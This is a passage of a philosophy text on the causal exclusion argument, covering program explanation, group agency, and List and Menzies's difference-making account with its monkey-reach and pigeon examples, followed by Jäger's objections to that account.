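One objection that does concern causes is that many supposed social powers are not intrinsic to the things said to have them, as Hansson Wahlberg (2018) argues in *Causal Powers and Social Ontology*. A ministry's ability to commit funds, for example, depends on banks and courts that treat its signature as binding. A change in the law could remove that ability overnight without changing the ministry's staff or offices. Elder-Vass allows that in such cases the power may belong to a larger whole, here one that also includes the banks and courts, but then the ministry is no longer the holder of the power. He has since argued, in *Material Parts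 in Social Structures* (2017), that social wholes often include objects as well as people. A list of related individuals would then leave out some of the causes, although an exclusionist could add the objects to the lower level too.

Even if companies have causal powers, it doesn't follow that their intentions cause anything. The company had the power to sue throughout the previous year, even when it had no wish to, so the power alone doesn't explain why it sued when it did. People usually explain the timing by the company's intention, but Elder-Vass's account of how a whole gets its powers leaves open whether the intention, or only the members' votes and orders, caused the company to use that power.

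## A cracked flask and a rising crime rate: program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed an account on which the company's intention helps to explain the suit even if only the members' votes and orders caused it. They worked it out in the late 1980s, mainly for minds and brains, and soon applied it to social science, though their best-known example concerns neither subject.

Someone boils water in a closed glass flask, and the flask cracks. One explanation is that a particular molecule struck a particular spot on the glass with enough momentum to break the bonds there. Another is that the water was boiling hot. In water that hot, some molecule was almost certain to strike the glass hard enough to crack it. If the molecule that broke the glass had been moving in another direction, a different one would probably have broken it moments later. A real flask cracks under the impacts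 of many molecules, but the argument stays the same if those impacts replace the single one.

### Programming and implementing

In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the temperature programs for the cracking, and the molecule implements it. The comparison is with software, where a sorting program ensures that a list of names comes out in alphabetical order, but currents in the computer's circuits physically carry out the sorting, and another machine could carry it out differently. A program explanation cites a property that ensures some lower-level cause or other will be there to produce the effect.

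Pettit, in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, published in 2017, gives a definition with two parts. A higher-level property programs for an effect when:

1. the property's actual realizer at any lower level gives rise to a realizer of the effect, and
2. any other possible realizer of the property at that level would also have done so.

The boiling water comes close to meeting both conditions. The actual motions of the molecules cracked the glass, and nearly all the other motions that would have made the water equally hot would have cracked it too. In principle, though, the molecules could move for an hour without any hitting the glass hard. Jackson and Pettit allowed for such cases by saying that a property programs for an effect if it makes the presence of a suitable cause probable. We also have to hold the surroundings fixed, since equally hot water might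 not crack a steel flask.

The temperature ensures that the flask cracks, but not that the crack starts near the neck at four seconds past noon. To explain the place and the moment, we need to know about the molecule. Similarly, the company's intention might explain why it sued, but not why the papers reached the court on a Tuesday.

Jackson and Pettit did not think that the temperature itself broke the glass. In *Program Explanation: A General Perspective* (1990), they called a property efficacious if it helps to produce the effect, and gave conditions under which a property is not efficacious. A property F is not efficacious if there is a distinct property G such that:

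1. F is efficacious only if G is,
2. F does not help to produce G, as one falling domino knocks over the next, and
3. F does not combine with G to produce the effect, as two people together push a car.

Let F be the temperature and G the molecule's momentum. The temperature could break the glass only if some molecule did. The temperature did not set the molecule moving earlier, because the water's being hot just consists in its molecules moving as they do. It also did not push the glass in addition to the molecule. Jackson and Pettit concluded that the temperature is causally relevant to the cracking but not causally efficacious. Their conditions serve much the same purpose as Kim's exclusion principle, which they accepted for causal efficacy.

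### Unemployment and crime

Suppose that unemployment rises in a city and crime then rises too. Each new burglary has its own history. One man loses his warehouse job, falls behind on the rent and burgles a house with an open window. But with so many people out of work, enough of them were likely to have a motive and an opportunity to steal that crime would have risen even if he had found another job. On Jackson and Pettit's account, the rise in unemployment programs for the rise in crime, and the desires and actions of particular people implement it. They explain the decline of religious practice in growing cities the same way. The model only describes what kind of explanation this would be, and criminologists would have to establish whether unemployment does raise crime.

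The molecular motions in the flask realize the water's temperature and exist at the same time as it, but the warehouse worker's motive is a later effect of losing his job. The fact that he and certain other people have no work realizes the unemployment. Applying Pettit's definition therefore means imagining that different people had lost their jobs and asking whether enough of them would have turned to theft. If the layoffs had fallen on older workers with savings, crime might not have risen. In that case, the level of unemployment did not program for the rise in crime, although something more specific, such as unemployment among young men, might have.

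Many theorists would still prefer the histories of the burglars because they assume that, other things being equal, a more fine-grained explanation is better. Jackson and Pettit (1992) attack this assumption in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*. They attribute it to Jon Elster, who holds that "a more detailed explanation is also an end in itself", and to Michael Taylor, who thinks a good explanation should be as fine-grained as possible.

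Their alternative, explanatory ecumenism, is the view that the two explanations give different information and neither can replace the other. The burglars' histories show how the rise in crime actually came about, while the unemployment figures show that it would have come about anyway, through other people, if some of those histories had gone differently. Which explanation is more useful depends on the purpose, since the story of the open window is little help to a city council that wants fewer burglaries next year, and the warehouse worker's lawyer can do little with the unemployment rate.

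Elster could reply that a complete individual-level account would include both kinds of information. If he knew what every resident would do after losing a job, he could work out that crime would have risen whoever was laid off. But he would then be relying on facts about thousands of people who kept their jobs and stole nothing. Those facts are not details of how the burglaries came about, so he would be giving up the idea that explanations get better as they get closer to the actual process.

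However, ecumenism does not refute the exclusion argument. It is a view about which explanations are worth having, and someone can value the structural explanation of crime while thinking that only individuals cause crime.

### Group agency

List and Pettit went further in the seventh chapter of their book *Group Agency* (2011), which asks whether groups can be responsible for what they do. They hold that a responsible agent must control its actions, and the exclusion argument seems to leave all the control with the members. They reply that the company controls the suit by programming for it, while the members control it by implementing it. List later described these in *Do group agents have free will?* as two distinct modes of causation, so the members' control does not replace the company's. In the book, List and Pettit also hold the members responsible for their part in what the group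 does, although Szigeti doubts that a group can gain control without lessening its members' responsibility.

How well the model fits a company depends on how the company is organized. In a firm with a large legal department, a colleague would have filed the complaint if the lawyer who did so had been ill. The firm's deputies, standing instructions and deadlines play a role similar to that of the many other fast molecules in the flask. In another firm, the only lawyer had doubts about the case and very nearly refused to file it. If her refusal would have ended the matter, the directors' decision did not ensure a suit, even though a suit followed. List and Pettit's reply therefore has to be checked for each company, and it will be stronger for some than for others.

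Whether something programs or implements also depends on which two levels are compared. The lawyer implements the company's intention when she files the papers. But her own intention to file them programs for her finger movements, which her neurons implement. So the model and the exclusion argument both apply to her intention in the same way as to the company's.

### Relevant but not efficacious

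Critics have taken the 1990 distinction as a concession to Kim, since under it the higher-level state does not produce anything. Someone who already knows which molecule hit the glass, where and how hard, learns nothing more about what broke it from hearing that the water was hot.

List and Pettit seem to take the concession back when they call programming a mode of causation, but the flask example is the same in 2011 as in 1990, and only the word has changed. If a cause has to produce its effect, the temperature did not cause the crack and the company's intention did not cause the suit. If a cause only has to ensure its effect, both were causes, and the exclusion principle is false, because the company's intention and the member profile can both ensure the suit. So the defense of groups depends on an argument that causes need not produce their effects, and the flask example by itself doesn't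 provide one.

The program model differs from Kim's own earlier proposal, supervenient causation, on which a higher-level state can have effects roughly by supervening on a lower-level state that has them. Demeter (2002), in *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences*, argues that philosophers on both sides have been wrong to treat the two models as versions of the same idea, and that reconstructing the claims about supervenience behind each model makes the mistake plain.

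Suppose a company's directors vote to sue by raising their hands, and one of them knocks over a glass of water while doing so. The company's decision supervenes partly on that raised hand, and the raised hand caused the spill. If supervening on a cause were enough to share in its effects, the decision would have caused the spill too. But the decision did not program for the spill, since almost any other way of reaching it would have left the glass standing. On the program model, then, the decision helps explain the suit but not the spill.

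### Sleeping pills and a cat on the keyboard

The model is less good at excluding properties defined by their effects. Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, is fairly confident that multiple realizability does not stop mental properties from being causally relevant, and thinks Woodward's difference-making account is probably the reason. She worries about functional properties, which are defined by their typical causes and effects. On this view, to be in pain is to be in some physical state or other that typically results from bodily damage and typically leads to things like wincing and swearing.

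Beebee compares this with explaining why someone fell asleep by saying that they took a soporific, which just means a substance that tends to cause sleep. The chemical made them sleep, and treating its being a soporific as a further cause counts the same thing twice. She also invents the term "letter-maker" for anything in a state that typically causes a letter to appear on her screen and typically results, at least in part, from her being at the computer. Her cat Fang is a letter-maker because he is standing on the "k" key. If he had not been a letter-maker, no "k" would have appeared, but his being one plainly did not cause the "k" to appear.

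Both properties satisfy Pettit's definition. Whatever chemical had made the pill a soporific, it would have brought on sleep, so being a soporific programs for sleep almost by definition. Pettit's definition does exclude another of Beebee's examples. Jagbir smiles at Jake, and he smiles back. Jagbir therefore has the property of smiling or climbing Everest, and Jake would not have smiled if she had lacked it, because the nearest situation in which she does neither is one in which she doesn't smile. But if she had been climbing Everest, he would have had no smile to return, so the property does not program for his smile, although his smile depends on it.

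The soporific example is not a problem for Jackson and Pettit, since they never said that programming properties produce anything. Beebee uses "causal relevance" in an everyday sense, and a property can lack it while being relevant in their technical sense. She also thinks that mental properties without causal relevance could still be useful and explanatory, which is close to what Jackson and Pettit said in 1990. Her argument is more of a problem for List and Pettit, who want programming to count as causation. They must then either explain why a pill's being a soporific does not cause sleep or accept that it does.

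Unemployment avoids this difficulty because nobody defines it as a tendency to cause crime. The company's intention to sue is a less clear case. A company that intends to sue will normally go on to do so, and this is part of what having the intention means. To that extent, the intention resembles the soporific. But it is also connected to what the company believes about its patent, how much it has set aside for legal fees and what settlement it would accept. If we learn that the company sued because it intended to, we can at least rule out that it filed the suit by mistake.

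### Programming and making a difference

Pettit's 2017 paper also defines difference-making in terms of programming, so that a property makes a difference to an effect when its presence programs for the effect and its absence programs for the effect's absence. Every difference-maker therefore programs for its effect, but a property can program for an effect without making a difference. Suppose that a new drug would have driven up crime that year by just as much even with full employment. The rise in unemployment could still program for the rise in crime, since crime would have gone up whoever had lost their jobs. But it would not make a difference, because crime would have gone up without it.

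Properties that are too specific can also program for an effect without making a difference to it. Take the board of five that voted four to one to sue, and suppose that the company sues whenever a majority votes for it. The exact pattern of votes programs for the suit, and so does the company's intention, which any of 16 patterns would have realized. The program model gives no reason to prefer one of these properties to the other. But if the exact pattern had been absent, the directors would have voted in one of the 31 other ways, 15 of which also lead to a suit, so the company might still have sued. Without the intention, it would not have sued, because none of the 16 patterns without a majority leads to a suit.

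Difference-making thus supports a stronger claim for the company than programming does. With programming, List and Pettit could say only that the company's intention is a cause alongside what the members do. With difference-making, the intention can be a cause of the suit when the exact pattern of votes is not. List still thinks the reply in *Group Agency* works for anyone who adopts the program model, but in *Do group agents have free will?* he prefers to defend corporate causation through difference-making. He asks there whether the difference-making cause of a group's action lies with the group or with its members.

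## A monkey's reach: when the intention is the cause and the neural state is not

Before List asked this about companies, he and Peter Menzies asked a similar question about a monkey that intends to reach for a piece of fruit and does so (*Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, 2009). A particular pattern of neural firing realizes the intention. According to Kim's exclusion principle, the firing causes the reach and the intention does not. List and Menzies argue that usually the intention is the cause and the exact firing pattern is not, even though the pattern is sufficient for the reach.

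The example comes from Woodward (2008), *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*, who took it from experiments in Richard Andersen's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology. Andersen wanted to build devices for paralyzed people that would detect what they intend to reach for and leave the details of the movement to a machine.

### Reading a monkey's intention

For *Cognitive Control Signals for Neural Prosthetics*, Musallam and colleagues (2004) implanted electrodes in three monkeys, mostly in the parietal reach region, which is toward the back of the brain and is active when an animal plans a reach. A monkey touched a green light at the center of a screen, and another light flashed away from the center for 300 milliseconds. The monkey then had to wait between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds, until the central light went off, before reaching for the place where the flash had been. After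 about 30 reaches in each direction, the researchers had a database linking the cells' firing rates during the wait to the target of the reach.

In the second part of each session, a computer used the database to guess the target from 900 milliseconds of firing during the wait. If the guess was right, a cursor appeared at the target and the monkey got a reward. If the monkey moved its hand before the wait was over, the researchers canceled the trial, so the computer was detecting a plan and not a movement. They needed to cancel these trials because nobody can instruct a monkey to think about reaching without reaching, as Andersen, Musallam and colleagues explain in *Cognitive Based Neural Prosthetics*.

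The computer predicted the target correctly 67.5% of the time with eight targets, compared with 12.5% by chance. List and Menzies attribute this figure to the parietal reach region, but it came from 16 cells in the dorsal premotor cortex, which is further along the same pathway. Recordings from eight cells in the parietal reach region gave 64.4% accuracy with four targets and 63.6% with six. The mistake doesn't affect the philosophical argument, which only requires that some cells encode the goal of a reach in their average firing rates.

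Many different firing patterns have the same average rate. A neuron that fires 18 times in 900 milliseconds has a rate of 20 spikes per second, whether the spikes come in a burst or at regular intervals. If we divide the 900 milliseconds into one-millisecond slots, the 18 spikes of this one neuron could in theory be arranged in more than 10³⁷ ways. So the intention seems to be multiply realizable. Let I₁ be the intention to reach for a certain object, A₁ the reach, and N₁₁ the exact firing pattern that realized I₁ on this occasion. Other patterns, such as N₁₂ and N₁₃, would have realized the same intention. List and Menzies ask whether I₁ or N₁₁ caused A₁.

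In the cursor trials, the computer worked from firing rates, so a different sequence of spikes with the same rates would have put the cursor in the same place. In an actual reach, the rest of the monkey's nervous system takes the place of the computer, and nobody designed it to ignore the timing of spikes. But there is some evidence that it tolerates variation in firing. Cells in the parietal reach region distinguished the targets more sharply when a monkey expected orange juice than when it expected water, so even the average rates for a given target varied. The monkeys could reach the target in either case.

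### Red, crimson and 150 milligrams

List and Menzies think N₁₁ is too specific to be the cause of the reach. They follow the philosopher Stephen Yablo, who held that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning just specific enough for it and no more. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, and its being red supervenes on its being crimson, so by the exclusion principle its being red did not cause the peck. This is hard to believe, since a person who heard that the pigeon pecked because the target was crimson might wrongly expect it to ignore a scarlet one.

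Yablo tests whether a property is proportional to an effect by comparing it with more specific and less specific properties. Red is proportional to the pecking because the pigeon would still have pecked at a red target that wasn't crimson, but would not have pecked at a colored target that wasn't red. In *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, Menzies divides Yablo's argument about minds into two steps. The first is that specific properties like crimson do not exclude general ones like red from being causes. The second is that mental properties are related to neural properties as red is to crimson, or in a similar way.

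List and Menzies accept the first step but do not want to rely on the second. Nothing could possibly be crimson without being red. Many physicalists make a weaker claim about minds, namely that a neural state guarantees an intention in worlds physically like ours, and they allow that a world with immaterial souls is possible. List and Menzies therefore define proportionality without assuming that intentions relate to neural states as red relates to crimson. On their account, the presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G when:

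1. G is present in every relevantly similar situation in which F is present, and
2. G is absent in every relevantly similar situation in which F is absent.

Suppose a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 milligrams, and only doses of 150 or more cure an illness. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. Taking at least 150 milligrams made the difference, since it meets both conditions. Taking more than 50 milligrams is not specific enough to meet the first condition, because a similar patient who took 100 would have stayed ill. Taking exactly 150 milligrams is too specific to meet the second, because a similar patient who took 200 would also have recovered.

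The target's being crimson fails the second condition if the target might instead have been scarlet. N₁₁ also fails it if the monkey might instead have had N₁₂ and made the same reach. The intention meets both conditions if the monkey reaches when it has the intention and doesn't when it lacks it. In that case, Kim's principle is false for causation as difference-making, because the intention caused the reach even though it supervened on N₁₁, which was sufficient for the reach.

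Kim would object that by causation he meant production. List and Menzies reply that he took the notion from Elizabeth Anscombe, that she treated it as primitive, and that neither of them explains it. They consider a definition on which a cause produces an effect if the effect would follow it under many different background conditions. But on that definition, a man's taking a contraceptive pill would produce his not getting pregnant. The example refutes the definition, but not the view that production needs no definition.

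List and Menzies (2017) have a better argument from scientific practice in *My brain made me do it*. They point out that a controlled experiment shows what happens with and without a factor, and that scientists take this as evidence of causation. On their view, it is evidence because causation is this kind of dependence of an effect on a factor. Someone who thinks causation is production has to add that dependence is a reliable sign of production. Kim could accept this, but he would then have to explain why the sign is unreliable for intentions.

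### The closest situations

Much depends on which situations are "relevantly similar". To make this precise, List and Menzies use David Lewis's account of counterfactual conditionals. We start with the actual situation, w, and place nested spheres of possible situations around it. The smaller the sphere, the more similar its members are to w. The conditional P □→ Q, "if P were the case, Q would be the case", is true in w if Q is true in all the P-situations in the smallest sphere that contains any. These are the closest P-situations. F then makes a difference to G when two conditionals are true:

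F □→ G, and ¬F □→ ¬G.

The definition requires that the spheres be nested, that the largest contain every situation under consideration, and that there be a smallest sphere containing a P-situation whenever P is possible. List and Menzies also prohibit reasoning backward from an effect to its cause. For example, low air pressure causes both a fall in the barometer and a storm. If we could argue that the pressure would have been higher, and the storm would not have come, if the barometer had not fallen, then the barometer's fall would count as a cause of the storm.

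List and Menzies depart from Lewis on one point. Lewis thought that no other situation is as similar to w as w itself, so his innermost sphere contains only w, a condition called strong centering. They require only weak centering, which means that w belongs to every sphere but other situations may share the innermost one.

Strong centering gives the wrong result in the drug example. The patient took 150 milligrams and recovered. Under strong centering, the closest situation in which he took more than 50 milligrams is the actual one, so it is true that if he had taken more than 50, he would have recovered. It is also true that if he had taken 50 or less, he would not have recovered. "More than 50 milligrams" would therefore count as making the difference, even though 100 milligrams would have left him ill. If the innermost sphere also contains a situation in which he took 100, the first conditional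 is false, as it should be.

List and Menzies give two other reasons against strong centering. First, Lewis himself held that some similarities don't matter when we evaluate counterfactuals, so a situation that differs from ours only in those respects seems to belong in the innermost sphere. Second, if someone stirred sugar into her tea, it would taste sweet, but it doesn't follow that it would taste sweet if she stirred in sugar and castor oil. Strong centering makes this kind of inference valid whenever both if-clauses are true. List and Menzies think it should be equally bad whether or not they are true. People use such conditionals to decide what to do, often before they know which if-clauses will turn out true.

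### When the intention and the firing pattern both make a difference

Kim's principle compares a sufficient state with a cause. List and Menzies also consider a revised principle that compares causes with causes. It says that if one state supervenes on another, distinct state, they do not both make a difference to the same effect. Let M be the monkey's intention, N the firing pattern that realizes it, and B the reach. The revised principle then says that these four conditionals are never all true:

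- (1a) M □→ B
- (1b) ¬M □→ ¬B
- (2a) N □→ B
- (2b) ¬N □→ ¬B

The intention (M) makes a difference to the reach if and only if (1a) and (1b) are both true. The firing pattern (N) makes a difference if and only if (2a) and (2b) are both true. M and N both hold in w, and every situation with N also has M, because N realizes M. If (1a) and (1b) are true, whether N makes a difference as well still depends on (2a) and (2b).

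(2a) follows. Since w lies in the innermost sphere and has both M and N, the closest M-situations and the closest N-situations are all in that sphere. Every N-situation has M, so the closest N-situations are among the closest M-situations, and by (1a) the monkey reaches in all of them.

(2b) requires that the monkey not reach in any of the closest situations without N. In some of these it may also lack the intention, M. Every situation without M is also without N, so no situation without M is closer than the closest situations without N. Any of the latter that also lack M are therefore among the closest situations without M, and by (1b) the monkey does not reach in them. The only situations left to check are those in which the monkey lacks N but still has the intention, because some other firing pattern realizes it.

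We can write f(¬N) for the set of closest situations without N. Then, given (1a) and (1b),

(2b) is true if and only if f(¬N) ∩ M ⊆ ¬B.

If the monkey's intention makes a difference to its reach, the exact firing pattern that realizes the intention does so too only if the reach is absent in all the closest situations where the monkey has the intention but not that pattern. The pattern would therefore be a cause alongside the intention only if every slight change to it that preserved the intention would have stopped the reach.

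List and Menzies call the general theorem their compatibility result. All four conditionals are true together if and only if:

1. B is present in all the closest M-situations,
2. B is absent in all the closest ¬M-situations, and
3. B is absent in all the closest ¬N-situations that are M-situations.

A system can meet all three conditions without contradiction, so even the revised principle is false for some systems. The third condition also holds trivially if none of the closest situations without N has the intention. If any disturbance of the firing pattern would have destroyed the monkey's intention, the intention and the pattern would both have made a difference.

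### Exclusion in both directions

When the revised principle holds for a system that has a cause at one of the two levels, it can hold in either direction. In upwards exclusion, the realizer makes a difference and the higher-level state does not. This happens if and only if (2a) and (2b) are true and at least one of the following is also true:

- B is absent in some closest M-situation that is a ¬N-situation, or
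- B is present in some closest ¬M-situation outside the smallest sphere that contains a ¬N-situation.

A pigeon trained to peck only at crimson things illustrates the first possibility. If a scarlet target is among the closest alternatives, the target's being red does not guarantee a peck, and its being crimson makes the difference. A pigeon that pecks at crimson and green but no other color illustrates the second, provided that the closest alternatives to a crimson target are other reds and green is further away. If the target had not been crimson, it would have been another red, and the pigeon would not have pecked. If it had not been red at all, it would have been green and the pigeon would have pecked, so its being red did not make the difference.

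In downwards exclusion, the higher-level state makes a difference and its realizer does not. This happens if and only if (1a) and (1b) are true and B is present in some closest ¬N-situation that is an M-situation. The pigeon that pecks at all red things is an example, and List and Menzies think the monkey is another.

Kim and most of his critics had considered only exclusion from below. Kim also held a causal inheritance principle, on which the causal powers of a supervenient state are identical to, or at least determined by, those of its realizer. This suggests that the intention could cause the reach only because the firing pattern did. List and Menzies prove nearly the opposite, that wherever the revised principle holds, the intention can make a difference to the reach only if the exact firing pattern does not. Their proof doesn't rely on anything specific to brains, so it applies equally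 to a group attitude and its realizer.

N₁₁ was still sufficient for the reach, and its impulses produced the arm's movement. The theorem implies only that it didn't matter whether the monkey had this exact pattern or another that would have realized the same intention. It also doesn't exclude less specific neural states. If the monkey's average firing rates occur in the same nearby situations as its intention, those rates pass the same test as the intention. A neuroscientist could then identify the intention with the rates. List and Menzies accept that some mental states may be identical with neural ones and regard this as an empirical matter.

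### How insensitive is insensitive?

List and Menzies call the causal relation between an intention M and an action B realization-sensitive if B is absent in all the closest ¬N-situations that are M-situations, where N is the intention's neural realizer. The relation is realization-insensitive if B is present in some of them. When the intention is a difference-making cause of the action, it excludes its realizer as a difference-making cause only if the relation is realization-insensitive; otherwise both are causes.

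"Some" is a weak requirement. Suppose the closest situations in which the monkey lacks N₁₁ but keeps its intention include a hundred other firing patterns, and the monkey would have reached with only one of them. The relation is still realization-insensitive. Condition (1a), which requires the monkey to reach in all the closest situations with the intention, rules this case out if the hundred patterns occur in the innermost sphere. But if that sphere contains only situations with N₁₁, and the hundred patterns occur in the next one, (1a) doesn't apply to them. The intention then counts as the cause and N₁₁ does not, even though the monkey would not have reached with 99 of the hundred other patterns.

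List and Menzies avoid this odd result in the cases they describe by putting some of the other realizers in the innermost sphere. The intention can then be a cause only if the monkey would have reached with every one of those realizers. Their account therefore secures a causal role for intentions when small variations in neural firing count as no real departure from the actual situation. That is plausible for spikes that come a few milliseconds early, but it is an assumption about similarity that does not follow from the theorem.

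### Rocks, letters and bullets

To support the assumption, List and Menzies appeal to what people ordinarily expect of causes. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls a causal claim insensitive to the extent that it would still hold if the circumstances had been different. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and the bottle shatters. It would also have shattered in a light wind, or if she and the bottle had been ten feet to the right. Suppose instead that Billy has promised to throw a rock at the bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle shatters. The shattering depends on her scratching only because of the promise, and it sounds odd to say without further explanation that she broke the bottle by scratching her nose.

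Woodward's main example comes from Lewis. Lewis writes a strong letter of recommendation, and the applicant gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else. The other candidate takes a job in another city, marries there and has descendants, who eventually die. Without the letter, these descendants would never have existed, so they would not have died. Woodward says that every audience laughed at the claim that the letter caused such a death, though nobody laughs at the claim that a point-blank shot caused one.

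The two cases differ in the stability of the conditional "if the cause occurs, the effect occurs." The shot would have killed in nearly any ordinary circumstances, but the letter would not have led to the death if one of the future spouses had left a bar a little earlier. The conditional "if the cause does not occur, the effect does not occur" is quite stable in the letter case, since the descendant would almost certainly not have existed without the letter. Yet the claim that the letter caused the death still seems defective. Woodward concludes that people care more about the stability of the first conditional than of the second.

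The changes in circumstances that matter depend partly on the subject. Economists want their generalizations to hold when relative costs or people's knowledge change, but do not worry that these generalizations would fail if consumers had brain surgery. List and Menzies suggest that the special sciences similarly require causal relations to hold when their physical realization changes. If so, most of the higher-level causal relations that these sciences accept meet the conditions for downwards exclusion.

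Woodward's article supports this only in part. His notion of sensitivity concerns background conditions distinct from the cause, such as the wind, while a different firing pattern is a different way for the cause itself to occur. His notion also comes in degrees, and a highly insensitive relation has to hold in most circumstances that are not far-fetched. Suppose an intention would still have led to a reach under only one in a hundred alternative firing patterns. It is realization-insensitive as List and Menzies define the term, but the relation looks fragile by Woodward's standard. Woodward also does not decide whether sensitive causal claims are false or only misleading. Under weak centering, the claim about the letter is false if the innermost sphere includes a world where the spouse leaves the bar early. Woodward has since defended his own approach, which differs in some respects from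 List and Menzies's, in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* (2014).

### One system at a time

List and Menzies conclude that the direction of exclusion depends on the system, so analyzing the concept of causation cannot settle it. Higher-level states may exclude their realizers as causes (downwards exclusion), the realizers may exclude the higher-level states (upwards exclusion), or neither may exclude the other. If a system has some cases of downwards exclusion, nonreductive physicalism is true of at least some of its higher-level states. If it has only upwards exclusion, and no cases in which both levels contain causes, nonreductive physicalism is false of it because its higher-level states cause nothing. For other systems, the question remains open.

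In 2017 List and Menzies applied this to the claim that neuroscience has refuted free will. The neuroscientist Sam Harris wrote that events in his brain, not he, chose coffee over tea. They answer that a neural state can be sufficient for a choice while the person's intention makes the difference. A skeptic would have to show that neural states are the difference-makers for every action, not just one. The answer works best against neural states that occur at the same time as the intention and realize it. List and Menzies also discuss a study in which John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues used brain scans to predict people's choices between two actions 7 to 10 seconds in advance. Activity that early does not obviously realize a later intention, so the theorem about realizers does not directly apply to it.

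They expect psychological experiments to show whether a mental state makes a difference to an action, by testing whether people act when they have it and don't when they lack it. Such experiments test (1a) and (1b), but establishing downwards exclusion also requires varying the firing pattern while the intention stays the same. A little of this variation occurred naturally in Andersen's monkeys, whose neurons did not fire in exactly the same way every time the monkeys planned the same reach. But whether the intention is the only cause also depends on which of the other firing patterns belong to the closest situations, and no recording can determine that.

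## A pigeon and two discs: objections to the difference-making reply

On List and Menzies's account, whether an exact realizer counts as a cause depends on what would have been there instead. Jäger (2021) bases an objection on this in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*. A pigeon called Sophie pecks at all red objects and nothing else. Scientists put a crimson disc and a blue disc in a box, draw one at random and show it to her. They draw the crimson one, and she pecks. In the usual version, the target might easily have been scarlet, so its being crimson made no difference. But this box contains no scarlet disc, so if the disc had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and Sophie would not have pecked.

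Let C mean that the disc is crimson, R that it is red, and K that Sophie pecks. List and Menzies want red to count as a cause of the pecking, so they need the first two lines below to be true. The third line describes the box.

1. R □→ K
2. ¬R □→ ¬K
3. ¬C □→ ¬R

Crimson passes the first half of the test, C □→ K, because the actual disc is both crimson and red. The closest crimson situations are therefore among the closest red ones, and by line 1 Sophie pecks in all of those.

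The second half takes two steps. Whatever is not red is not crimson either, so "not red" covers the same situations as "not crimson and not red". Line 2 can therefore be rewritten:

4. (¬C ∧ ¬R) □→ ¬K

List and Menzies's semantics, like Lewis's, permits the inference from A □→ B and (A ∧ B) □→ D to A □→ D. Applied to lines 3 and 4, it gives:

5. ¬C □→ ¬K

So if red is a cause of the peck, crimson is one too. List and Menzies could accept this, since their compatibility result allows a state and its realizer both to make a difference. Jäger thinks it is the wrong answer, because Sophie's training is the same as before and the exact shade seems just as superfluous as it did when a scarlet disc was available. Yablo had made a similar point about Socrates drinking hemlock. Suppose Socrates is such a sloppy eater that if he had not guzzled the hemlock, he would not have drunk it at all. His death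 then depends on the guzzling, although drinking would have been enough to kill him.

The objection is strong against List and Menzies because they want causes to be no more specific than their effects require, and what an effect requires doesn't depend on which discs are in the box. The objection would matter less to someone who only wanted to prevent the peck, since the only way to do that with these two discs is to swap the crimson one for the blue one.

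### How wide is the innermost sphere?

Jäger's second objection concerns weak centering, which lets other situations share the innermost sphere with the actual one. Suppose a woman waves for a taxi. Two candidate causes are her intention to wave for a taxi and her intention to wave, whether at a taxi or at a friend. If she waves for a taxi in every situation in the innermost sphere, both intentions are causes. If we widen the sphere to include a situation in which she waves at a friend, only the more specific intention is a cause. If we also include a situation in which she intends to wave for a taxi but gets distracted, neither intention is a cause. List and Menzies do not explain how wide the sphere should be.

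Jäger doubts that ordinary speech can settle whether a true antecedent and a true consequent are enough to make a conditional true. Suppose Anna bets Beth a dollar that if she flicked the switch, the light would turn on. She flicks it and the light turns on. Beth can't refuse to pay just because the cable is brittle and the light might easily have stayed off. The flick and the light are enough to make the conditional true, as strong centering implies.

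Jäger also proves that whenever List and Menzies count both a state and its realizer as causes, one of them no longer counts if we add to the innermost sphere a single situation in which the state has a different realizer. If the effect is absent in that situation, the state no longer guarantees it, and if the effect is present, it no longer depends on the actual realizer. Without a rule for the size of the sphere, a state and its realizer might never both be causes, and the revised exclusion principle might be true after all.

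Two other critics, Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, give the best reply in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*. They read List and Menzies's conditionals as claims about an ideal experiment in which someone brings about A and checks for B. Even if A and B both actually happened, B might not happen in the experiment. Anna's bet was about a single flick, whereas an electrician wants to know whether the switch works. This is a good reason to give up strong centering, but it doesn't settle the size of the sphere, because the electrician still has to decide how much shaking of the cable a fair test should include.

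### Jäger's repair

Jäger proposes a different test, adapted from Yablo, that works with strong centering. Call z a higher-level event relative to x if x cannot occur without z, as the disc cannot be crimson without being red. Then:

- x is required for y if, for every higher-level event z that is not badly disjunctive, (¬x ∧ z) □→ ¬y.
- x is enough for y if no distinct lower-level event is required for y.

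A difference-making cause is an event that is both required and enough for its effect. The disc's being crimson is not required, even when the only other disc is blue, because Sophie would still have pecked if the disc had been another shade of red. The disc's being colored is not enough, because Sophie would not have pecked unless it was red.

The clause about disjunctive events deals with a problem that Matthew McGrath raised for Yablo. Suppose Sophie also pecks at anything with a worm on it. Every red disc is "red or wormy". If this disc had been red or wormy without being red, it would have had a worm on it, and she would still have pecked. The disc's being red would then not be required for her pecking. Jäger therefore ignores events like being red or wormy. He suggests that an event is badly disjunctive if we can split it into alternatives that are all much more natural than the event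 itself. Pain is acceptable on this criterion, since it seems no less natural than the detailed neural states that might realize it.

The revised exclusion principle, that a state and its realizer are never both causes of the same effect, now follows. Suppose that z realizes x and that both cause y. Since x is a cause, it is enough for y, so z is not required. But z is also a cause, so it is required, which is a contradiction.

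This does not rescue Kim's conclusion. On his principle, a realizer excludes the higher-level state if the realizer is merely *sufficient* for the effect, and Jäger agrees with List and Menzies that this is false. An intention can still be a cause when its neural realizer is not. A drawback of the repair is that it makes the full cause a long conjunction. Sophie would not have pecked at a red disc if someone had immobilized her, so the disc's being red is not enough by itself. The full cause also includes her being able to move, being near the disc and having enough light to see by. Jäger accepts this and treats the disc's being red as one part of the whole cause.

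### Every alternative, or only some?

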